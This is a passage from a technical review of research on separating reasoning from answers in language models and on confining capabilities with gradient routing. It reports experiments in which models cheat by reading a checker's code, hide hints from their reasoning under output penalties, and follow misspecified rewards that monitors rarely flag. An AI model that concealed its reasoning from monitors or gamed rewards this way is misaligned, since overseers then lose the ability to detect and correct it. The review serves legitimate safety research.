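The paper also assigns one stream to audit. This stream reads the problem and the solution as another stream writes the solution, and points out mistakes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.8% to 61.4%. Su and colleagues say the gains came largely from correcting the format of answers, not from checking the reasoning, which is much harder. This happened even though the auditor had its own stream and could see everything it needed to check the reasoning.

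### Concerns that don't reach the answer

For the monitoring tests, Su and colleagues fine-tuned larger models with ten streams: one for input, one for the answer and eight for thoughts. Each thought stream had an assigned function, such as analysis, scepticism, intuition or free association. These streams are meant to give the model room for side remarks, so that it writes down considerations it would leave out of an ordinary chain of thought.

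They presented each model with 50 everyday situations that raise a health, financial, legal or other concern. For example, a question about extreme dieting should bring to mind the risk to the heart. Another language model judged whether each concern appeared in the thoughts and whether it appeared in the answer. The score is the share of situations in which at least one concern appeared in the thoughts but not in the answer:

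| Model | Original (95% interval) | With ten streams (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.07 (0.00–0.14) | 0.42 (0.30–0.56) |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.06 (0.00–0.14) | 0.44 (0.30–0.58) |

The intervals are wide because there are few situations, but they don't overlap. The change is real, though it has at least two possible explanations besides the separate streams.

One possible explanation is the training data. The ten-stream models learned from 3,864 conversations that Claude models had written specially for this format, with all eight thought streams filled in. A model that sees thousands of examples of a sceptical voice raising doubts will probably learn to raise doubts. The ten-stream models were compared with the original models, which never saw these conversations. The security experiment had a single-stream control trained on the same data, but this one did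 not. A suitable control would learn from the same conversations, with the eight streams written one after another in an ordinary chain of thought. If it raised just as many concerns, the conversations would explain the result. Separate streams would still have a practical advantage, since a model using them can produce eight lines of thought in about the time an ordinary model needs for one.

The other explanation is that the score rises when a model leaves more out of its answer. Suppose the original model thinks of the risk to the heart and warns the user. It scores zero because the concern appears in both its thoughts and its answer. If the new model thinks of the same risk but doesn't mention it in its answer, it scores one. A monitor can learn more from the new model, but the user gets a worse answer. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from extra thoughts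 and how much from missing warnings.

The other monitoring results are weaker. When a language model used the 27-billion-parameter model's thoughts to classify covert behaviour, its accuracy rose from 0.26 (0.14–0.38) to 0.44 (0.30–0.58), but these intervals overlap. Guessing would give about 0.17. Su and colleagues write that the stream models did better on all four of their measures. However, one of these measures was how often possible monitoring came up in the model's thoughts but not in its answer, and for the larger model it fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.74.

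None of these tests removes a thought stream to see whether the answer changes, so they show what the model writes in the streams but not whether its answers depend on them. The models also learned only from examples, and further training with rewards for good answers could change what the thought streams contain.

### Separate weights for thinking and answering

Giving each mode of a model some weights of its own is a stronger form of separation. Many language models let the user choose between a long reasoning mode and a direct answer mode by adding a control word to the prompt. In direct mode, they often reason anyway, writing words such as "wait" and "hmm". *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) calls this reasoning leakage. It is a failure to switch modes, unlike the leakage found in concept layers.

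Each layer of these models applies attention, then a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert makes two copies of the feed-forward part, one for thinking and one for direct answers. A fixed rule selects the copy that matches the last control word in the prompt, and every layer uses that copy for the whole response. The two modes share everything else, including attention. The model takes up about 1.67 times as much storage as an ordinary one but needs no more computation per token.

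Let r be the chosen mode, θ_r the weights of its copy, θ_{1−r} those of the other copy, and θ_sh the shared weights. During training,

∂L/∂θ_{1−r} = 0, while ∂L/∂θ_r ≠ 0 and ∂L/∂θ_sh ≠ 0

A thinking example can't alter the copy that writes direct answers, but it does alter the attention that both copies depend on.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary model that started from the same weights and learned from the same 54,000 examples, half of them for each mode. These are the results in direct mode for Qwen3-4B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems:

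| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflective words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Path-Lock Expert | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

Accuracy in thinking mode was about the same for both (60.0% and 61.3%). The separate weights clearly helped, but 4,101 tokens is long for a direct answer. The researchers had also removed any direct-answer example that contained reflective words, so the model may have learned to work through a problem without writing "wait". With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model already wrote almost no reflective words on these problems, and the benefit was in accuracy, which rose from 3.3% to 26.0%.

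Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining reflective words come from the shared attention, which still carries habits from earlier training. Consistent with this, the number of these words rose with the starting model's tendency to reason, from 0.02 per answer for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.35 for the version of Qwen3-4B in the table and 0.39 for one that already had both modes. But both feed-forward copies also start with the old model's weights, so the habits could persist there too.

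Another of their experiments suggests that sharing attention during training does little harm by itself. Starting from a version of Qwen3-4B with no instruction training, they compared Path-Lock Expert with a separate model trained only on direct answers. Path-Lock Expert wrote 0.09 reflective words per answer in direct mode, compared with 12.4 in thinking mode. The model trained only on direct answers wrote 0.07. But both models got fewer than 5% of the problems right, so this may not hold for more capable models.

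The separation also depends on the training data. With the version of Qwen3-4B that already had both modes, Path-Lock Expert wrote no reflective words in direct mode after training on a simpler set of problems, but the same architecture wrote 0.39 per answer after training on a harder set with longer reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure the separation again whenever the training mixture changes. The rule that selects a copy will keep working after any amount of further training, but the selected copy may start to reason at length again if the new examples favour it.

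## Separating the reasoning from the answer during reinforcement learning

Path-Lock Expert and the models with several thought streams learned from examples. In reinforcement learning, developers can also separate thinking from answering by computing the reward from the answer alone. The model then has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good, so the reasoning should remain a useful record for anyone checking whether the model cheated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares this to the way people can think privately without punishment.

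OpenAI found that training against a monitor that reads the reasoning can produce bad behaviour the monitor doesn't detect, and proposed training only against monitors that read the output. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this proposal in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and found that penalizing something in the answer can also remove it from the reasoning. This is feedback spillover, a change in the reasoning caused by rewards based only on the answer. The access limit holds, because the scoring code still has no access to the reasoning, but the reasoning may no longer serve its purpose of showing readers how the model reached its answer.

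### How the reward reaches the reasoning

Let c be the reasoning and a the answer, both written in response to the same question. The model writes c first and then a, so

log π(c, a) = log π(c) + log π(a | c)

where π is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. Suppose the reward is T − P, where T is for solving the task and P is a penalty for some feature of the answer, such as mentioning a hint. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights, is the average over many attempts of

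(T − P) ∇log π(c) + (T − P) ∇log π(a | c)

Here ∇log π(c) is the change to the weights that would make this reasoning more likely, and the reward determines how strongly training makes that change. Neither T nor P depends on c directly, but the penalty can still affect the reasoning through each term.

The second term is meant to change only the answers. But if the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, a model that learns to leave hints out of its answers may also learn to leave them out of its reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover.

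The first term applies the answer's reward to the reasoning. A model tends to repeat in its answer what it just wrote in its reasoning, so reasoning that leaves out the hint is more often followed by an answer that avoids the penalty. Training then makes that kind of reasoning more likely, an effect called conditional spillover. A theoretical analysis, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning steps in general. Rewarding verified answers reinforces a step only to the extent that it makes success more likely, so training can settle on a wrong sequence of steps.

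There is independent evidence that shared weights carry habits between thinking and answering. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models only in direct mode and rewarded them only for correct final answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17% to 43%, and its use of reflective words and phrases rose from 1.3 to 13 per response.

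Zhu and colleagues then identified a small part of the model's internal activity that differed between its direct and thinking modes. Replacing that part with values from the original model removed 75% of the improvement. The experiment shows that the two modes are closely connected. It does not show that a penalty on answers will change the reasoning, because the habits moved from thinking into answering and raised the reward, whereas habits that carry over from answers into reasoning might not raise it.

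### Mind and Face, and reward targeting

Each route has its own remedy. One remedy is to use two models, a "Mind" that writes the reasoning and a "Face" that reads it and writes the answer. Drori and colleagues took this idea from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Because the two models have separate weights, changes to the Face that make its answers more acceptable can't alter the Mind.

The other remedy is reward targeting, which leaves the penalty out of the update to the reasoning. The reasoning earns credit for solving the task, and only the answer pays for the penalized feature. If C stands for ∇log π(c) and A for ∇log π(a | c), these are the updates to the weights that write the reasoning:

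| Method | Update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (T − P)C + (T − P)A |
| Mind and Face | (T − P)C |
| Reward targeting | T·C + (T − P)A |
| Both | T·C |

Separate weights remove the A term, but the penalty remains in the C term. Suppose the Mind mentions a hint in half of its reasoning samples, and the Face solves the task either way. The Face mentions the hint in 80% of its answers when the reasoning does, and in 20% when it doesn't. If solving the task earns 1 point and mentioning the hint in the answer loses 1 point, reasoning with the hint earns 0.2 on average and reasoning without it earns 0.8. Training will teach the Mind to leave the hint out, even though the two models share no weights and no scorer has read the reasoning. Under reward targeting, both kinds of reasoning earn 1, so this pressure disappears.

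The pressure also weakens as the Face improves. If the Face learns to mention the hint only 10% and 5% of the time in the two cases, the difference in reward falls from 0.6 to 0.05. But the reward doesn't train the Mind to mention the hint again once it has stopped, so the outcome could depend on which model learns faster.

Using both remedies together still doesn't isolate the Mind completely, because T depends on what the Face does with the reasoning. If a penalized Face solved more tasks when the reasoning left out the hint, the task reward alone would reinforce leaving it out.

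### Three tests

Drori and colleagues tried the remedies in three environments. In each, they also applied the penalty's check to the reasoning to measure how often a monitor would detect the feature there, but they never used that measurement in training.

- In the terminal task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit the answer to a checking program. The researchers randomized the correct answer, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read it from the program's code. One version penalized the word "verifier" in the output, and another used a language model to judge whether the output mentioned reading the code.
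- In the polynomial task, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied if the answer contained the fully expanded derivative, which the model could avoid writing by using the product rule.
- In the question-answering task, Qwen3-4B received a question with a randomized correct answer and a hint that gave the answer away. A language model judged whether the output mentioned the hint.

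The results are averages over ten runs. The reward is the total of the task reward and the penalty, and the numbers are approximate:

| Task | Penalty alone: reward | Penalty alone: detected in reasoning | Both remedies: reward | Both remedies: detected in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, penalized word | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Terminal, language-model judge | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
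| Polynomials | high | near 0 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Questions with hints | high | low | near 0 | about the same as without a penalty |

Every environment showed spillover. The terminal task with a judge is a better test than the one with a penalized word, because a model might stop using a particular word altogether. With the judge, the effect was smaller in absolute terms. Detection fell from 0.17 without a penalty to 0.06 with one, so the monitor was already missing most cases before spillover.

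The remedies worked well on the terminal and polynomial tasks but not on the questions with hints. There, using both remedies preserved the mentions in the reasoning but left the total reward near zero, while using either one alone gave a higher reward but prevented less of the spillover. A total near zero could mean either that the answers were wrong or that they were right but kept incurring the penalty. The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning that they improve either monitoring or performance without worsening the other, but that description fits only the terminal and polynomial tasks.

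The polynomial result also needs a different interpretation from the others, because a model that stops writing the expanded derivative may have stopped using it rather than started concealing it. Drori and colleagues concede this and treat the task as a case where a penalty on answers changes the kind of reasoning a model does. The questions with hints are better evidence of concealment, because the model could get high rewards only by using the hint, yet its reasoning mentioned the hint much less.

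### How far the results generalize

An earlier version of this work, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), used Qwen3-4B and a similar terminal task. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with several caveats. He said the model needed little or no reasoning to cheat and, with only one task, could learn habits specific to it. He added that the researchers had made an honest solution impossible, so the model had to cheat to earn any task reward. They had also designed the reward to discourage openness about cheating, which he considered about as close as one can get to scoring the reasoning without reading it.

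Shah also was not alarmed by the size of the effect. The judge's score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, while the share of tasks passed fell by 11 percentage points. This could mean that such rewards make models less capable, which would give developers a reason to avoid them. It could also mean that the penalty was reducing the bad behaviour itself.

The researchers accepted the caveats but replied that they hadn't had to search hard for the effect. Penalizing the two phrases in their word experiments was the first thing they tried. They also ran the judge experiment for 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000. The score for the reasoning fell further, to 0.05. The pass rate was 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. This was a single run, but it weakens the argument that spillover necessarily reduces performance.

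The November paper uses more than one task, which answers the earlier objection, and two of its models are larger. But cheating is still easy in the terminal and question-answering tasks, and the reward still depends on it. The experiments therefore show that spillover can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

Another researcher, Tomek Korbak, expected spillover to weaken as models grow and receive more training in reasoning. Korbak also suggested giving the reasoning and the answer separate vocabularies, which would make it harder for a penalty on a word in one to affect the other.

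The research note gives some support to the distinction between the two routes. In the experiment that penalized the phrase "ground truth", using a separate Mind and Face made the phrase more common in the reasoning in only 5 of 10 runs. One would expect this if separate weights close one route and leave the other open, but ten runs can't rule out other explanations.

### When the answer doesn't need the reasoning

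Drori and colleagues say their results don't contradict earlier work in which concealment seemed not to occur when a model needed its reasoning to complete the task. A model that has to write out a step to use it loses the task reward if it leaves the step out. In Drori and colleagues' tasks, the model could leave out the penalized material and still succeed.

Many tasks may allow this. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. Let p_k be the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Their measure averages the difference between the two over every possible cut:

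CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model's answer was set before it started reasoning.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks, rewarding only the answer. The score for how much the answer depended on the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and 18 finished below 0.1. On tasks where the reasoning ended up mattering little, training the model to answer directly gave similar accuracy. The score rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. So rewarding the answer doesn't ensure that the model uses its reasoning, and a developer who wants to rely on the reasoning has to check this for each task.

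Yu and colleagues could raise the score without losing accuracy by rewarding it directly, along with whether another model could reach the answer from the reasoning. This improves the record by making the reward depend on the reasoning, which gives up the original separation.

The reasoning can become uninformative even when the reward does not penalize openness. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026), Yan and Hewitt trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked for fair comparisons of two responses but rewarded a preference for those written by Gemini. A programming task rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

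By the end of training, the models trained on the wrong reward did what that reward favoured 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. In most of them, the models kept reasoning about the task as the prompt described it.

This differs from spillover because the reasoning needn't have changed. The second term of the gradient can train a model to write a long answer whatever its reasoning contains. A separate Face wouldn't prevent that, since the Face could learn the rewarded behaviour by itself, much as an executor can learn to ignore a plan. Reward targeting wouldn't help either, because there is no separate penalty to leave out.

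Yan and Hewitt's own remedy is to tell the model what the reward seems to favour. A language model reads attempts that earned different rewards and writes this description, which goes into the prompt during training. The model being trained then discusses the rewarded behaviour more openly in its reasoning. This raised their two monitoring scores by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points, and the developer does not need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

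### Evidence from the largest models

Developers of the largest models have reported smaller effects. OpenAI tracked two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs with 13 evaluations and found no material loss in how well a monitor could predict behaviour from the reasoning. The monitor's predictions even improved in the early steps. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might still learn to avoid reasoning that tends to lead to low-reward answers, which is the conditional route. The evaluations tracked each run over time and didn't compare runs with and without a particular penalty on answers, so they could have missed a narrow effect of the kind Drori and colleagues found.

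The access limit can also fail. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know whether it significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. A programmer can fix this error by withholding the reasoning from the reward code, but spillover occurs even when that code works correctly.

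Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls it very plausible that spillover has a larger effect than the small amount of accidental grading OpenAI found in its own training. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt makes an informed guess that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is indirect pressure on models that don't strongly distinguish their thinking from their output.

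Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete, but it expects sophisticated step-by-step reasoning to appear in the text when the model depends on it. In one test, paraphrasing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems didn't reduce its performance, so the useful content seemed to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is consistent with the view that necessary reasoning stays visible, but some harmful acts may require very little reasoning.

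Changing the reward also can't remove habits a model already has when reinforcement learning begins. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. So a developer who closed both routes today could still start with a model that inherited the effects of older rewards.

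## Training rules that confine capabilities to chosen parameters

Reward targeting limits where a penalty counts, but a training rule can also limit which weights each example may change. For example, a developer who wants a public model that knows little virology could let virology texts update only a small set of weights, then delete those weights before release. Armstrong and colleagues found no removable biomedical part in finished language models, but with this kind of rule the developer chooses the part in advance.

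Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set out the general method. In backpropagation, the gradient g(v) at any point v in a network comes from the points u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α, which the developer can set differently for each example:

g(v) = Σ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training, and an α of 0 blocks the signal. A program can do this with a stop-gradient. For a layer's output h and a mask m between 0 and 1, it computes

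m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h)

The sum always equals h, so the layer's output stays the same, but only the fraction m of the training signal passes back.

The code prevents a labelled virology text from changing the protected weights during training. The removable weights are meant to hold everything the model knows about virology, but they may not, because training on unlabelled texts and related subjects could store the same knowledge in the protected weights.

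### Absorption

A developer who can label virology texts could leave them out of the training data, which is called data filtering. But some virology texts always go unlabeled, and the model learns from them. Cloud and colleagues found that under gradient routing, much of what a model learns from these unlabeled texts also ends up in the removable weights, an effect they call absorption.

A made-up example with two weights shows how deleting a removable weight can lose more than filtering the training data would. Suppose the system predicts r + f, where r is a general weight and f a removable one. Both start at zero, the correct value is 1, and the loss is (r + f − 1)²/2. Half the examples have labels and update only f, while the other half update both weights. So f grows twice as fast as r, and learning stops at f = 2/3 and r = 1/3. Deleting f removes two-thirds of what the system learned.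 If the labelled half were filtered out instead, r would reach 1.

The removable weight, f, protects r by reducing the error that would otherwise train r. This works only if f is active on unlabelled examples. In DEMix, an older design, each text activates only one of two modules, so unlabelled texts train the general module.

Cloud and colleagues compared these methods on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the data. Whenever some of those stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained each model on 64 of the stories. DEMix failed unless every story had a label. With complete labels, filtering's removal held up best after retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew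 with the amount of data routed.

Absorption can extend to related content. In one model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single internal number, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen weights raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After the researchers briefly repaired the model on web text and retrained it on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology texts and 0.03 higher on web text. The deletion had damaged the whole model, and its effect was larger on virology only after the repair.

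### Selective gradient masking

Deleting weights does less damage if the rest of the model has practised without them. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, added this practice to the training rule. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Removable weights while processing it | Updates removable weights? | Updates other weights? |
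|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | on | yes | no |
| Unlabelled | on | yes | yes |
| Labelled as general | off | no | yes |

Also unlike the earlier version, the method computes every gradient normally and then sets those for the protected weights to zero. That version stopped gradients partway through the network, which distorted the gradients for other layers and still let target texts change some weights that should have been protected.

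To test the method on real text, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology, and deleted them after training. They then fine-tuned the whole model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The more biology text this took, the more thorough the removal had been:

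| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU is an unlearning method that is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it to scramble its internal representations of the target texts. The knowledge came back seven times faster after RMU than after selective gradient masking, which suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Selective gradient masking did about as well as filtering, which is roughly the best possible result because a filtered model never saw the articles.

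The masked model was slightly worse at predicting general articles, performing about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less computing power (the paper gives both figures). This may have slowed its relearning a little. When the researchers stopped training a filtered model early to match the masked model's general performance, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages.

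The researchers also measured absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. They tried to remove Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. That equivalent amount, as a proportion of the unlabeled Spanish, fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but Spanish is an easy case, since Armstrong and colleagues could separate languages even in ordinary models.

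### Several removable modules

A developer may want to offer virology to one customer and cybersecurity to another. With filtering, each combination requires its own training run. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, described GRAM, which trains all the combinations at once. Each layer has a large core network and a small auxiliary module for each special domain. For an input h, the output is

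core(h) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h)

where Eᵢ is the module for domain i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on the training text determines which module is on, so no learned router is involved. Two settings trade isolation against competence:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch of, say, virology text updates the core as well as the virology module. A higher value makes the complete model better at virology but leaves more virology behind when someone removes the module.
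- Core robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen module is on while the core learns from general text. This teaches the core to work with or without the modules, but the random modules interfere with learning if the value is too high.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They set the auxiliary spread to 0.5, so about half the batches from each special domain also changed the core. Even so, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. The rule evidently still works when many batches update the core directly, perhaps because the module is always on for those batches and much of the learning happens there, as it did in f in the two-weight example.

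GRAM's main advantage over filtering appeared when half the data had no labels. The researchers measured the capability that remained in the removed domains as the share of ordinary training that would give the same performance. That share was 0.60 after GRAM and 0.85 after filtering. Part of the 0.60 is probably general skill with language, which helps a model predict virology papers even if it knows no virology.

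With complete labels, a simpler method did almost as well as GRAM. It trains the core without the special domains, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each domain. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on. GRAM's modules worked together even though they had never trained together, so a single training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations.

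The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with one run each at the two largest. Removal became more effective as the models grew, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. The removed knowledge was also harder to restore in larger models, but the test may exaggerate this because it always used about 0.5 million tokens, while the original training data grew with the model. That is less than a hundredth of what Shilov and colleagues needed to restore biology knowledge. Roland and colleagues call the test a limited adversary and expect that a larger token budget would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

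GRAM's core includes attention and embeddings, so deleting a module leaves both in place. When Shilov and colleagues let biology data update the attention parameters in their own method, the trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge became worse than with either filter. Roland and colleagues don't know whether GRAM's separation would last through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which nearly every commercial model goes through.

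### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

These methods have to start with an untrained model. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduced REX, which works on mixture-of-experts models that have already learned the hazardous material. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX has four steps:

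1. In each layer, it finds the eight experts that hazardous texts use most relative to general texts, copies them, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous texts may update only the copies, and general texts only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Both update the routers, and extra terms in the loss steer hazardous texts towards the copies.
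3. It removes the copies and applies RMU to clean up what remains.
4. It puts the copies back for ordinary fine-tuning, then removes them again before release.

In the second step of the main biology experiment, the copies had a learning rate of zero, so hazardous texts changed only the routers. The copies contained hazardous knowledge because REX had duplicated experts that already contained it, while the original experts lost some of that knowledge.

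Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens:

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies removed, no clean-up | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies removed, then clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with copies attached, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
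| Fine-tuned after removal and clean-up | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU baseline, fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The paper's headline result is that fine-tuning raised the Qwen3.5 score only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while it raised the score of the RMU baseline, the strongest alternative before fine-tuning, from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the 42.8% comes from fine-tuning with the copies attached. That test is appropriate for a developer who does all the fine-tuning and then removes the copies, but people who download the public model don't have them. In the fifth row, which is the closest test of their situation, the score rose to 63.0%.

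On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning after removal brought the score back almost exactly to its level before the RMU clean-up. A natural explanation is that fine-tuning undid RMU but did not restore the knowledge removed with the copies. Gemma 4 doesn't fit this pattern, because its score stopped rising well below the earlier level. Removal still helped on all three models, but on Qwen3.5 only about 20 points of the 50-point reduction lasted through fine-tuning.

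The fine-tuning data also contained no life-science material, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the remaining weights. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the attention weights and the experts shared by every token keep some of this knowledge, because the second step never changes them. Fine-tuning the public model on biology papers could presumably recover more.

### Protecting a robot's understanding of language

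Some training rules protect a module without making any part of the model removable. The company Physical Intelligence builds robot models from a backbone, already trained on images and text, and a smaller action module that produces precise movements. The action module starts with random weights, so in ordinary joint training its early errors flow back into the backbone and damage what the backbone has learned. One robot trained this way, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of trash instead.

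In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) put a stop-gradient between the backbone and the action module to stop the action module's errors from changing the backbone. The backbone still has to learn about movement, so it trains separately to predict the robot's actions as a series of tokens. Freezing the backbone instead gave 0% performance, because its earlier training had included no robot data.

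When putting objects in a drawer, the robot followed instructions better with the stop-gradient than without it. An older model that learned only from continuous movements needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Most of the speedup probably comes from predicting actions as tokens, since another earlier model that predicted only tokens learned about as quickly. Training on both tokens and continuous movements takes about 20% more computation.

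Continued training on ordinary images and text can also protect the backbone. In some tests, models trained this way followed instructions well without the stop-gradient. Driess and colleagues report that even with the stop-gradient, the robot sometimes ignored its instructions, probably because the training data let it infer the task from the scene. The stop-gradient can't prevent this, because the backbone can learn to make the same inference from its own training.

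### Grouping experts by document

Another rule groups experts by subject without any topic labels. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, experts often specialize in such things as prepositions or punctuation, so a single page of biology uses most of them. In May 2026, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, made every token in a document choose from the same pool of experts. If p_t is the router's set of probabilities for token t and the document has T tokens, the pool is

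D = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) Σ p_t

The size d varies at random during training, so the model learns to work with pools of many sizes. The only information the rule needs is where each document begins and ends.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Its experts formed groups for subjects such as health, politics and film reviews. When the researchers kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for an ordinary model. With 12.5% of the experts, it fell by about 3 points, compared with 15 for the ordinary model. The complete model performed about as well as the ordinary one, though slightly worse at school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%).

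These tests show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, which helps people who want to run the model on a smaller computer. But the other experts may have the same knowledge. To show that biology had been removed, a developer would need to delete the biology experts and find that the remaining ones fail at it. Wang and colleagues mention switching off risky subjects only as a future direction.

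### Knowledge that overlaps

Even perfect labels can't separate capabilities that depend on the same knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model without biology also became worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where it performed only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38% less computing power. Filtering out biology alone was equivalent to a 7% reduction, and filtering out the related subjects too was equivalent to a 67% reduction. REX had a similar side effect. On Qwen3.5, the biology version lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health accounted for 15% of the questions but more than half of the decrease.

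Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing could improve this trade-off by removing a narrower set of abilities than a filter can. The Wikipedia result gives this some support because the masked model kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the model trained on strictly filtered data, while predicting biology text worse. But someone who understands general biology can work out much of what a virology paper says. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is.

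### Dispositions

A developer might also want to remove a disposition, such as a tendency to cheat. This requires more than removing knowledge, because the model has to do something sensible in place of the deleted behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues tried a simple version in which an agent moved around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond, but the training program could tell the two apart only in some episodes, which were labelled so that the agent could see which ones they were. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost in labelled episodes and to head for a nearby ghost in the others. The researchers then used gradient routing to train separate diamond and ghost modules on the labelled episodes, and used only the diamond module afterward. With 5% of squares labelled, this worked about as well as the other methods with six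 times as many labels.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to language models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of weights to a model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training on that attempt updates only the deletable weights; otherwise it updates both sets. The kept weights also train by themselves on a different programming task where cheating is impossible, so that the model still works after the deletion. In the main experiment, the monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating.

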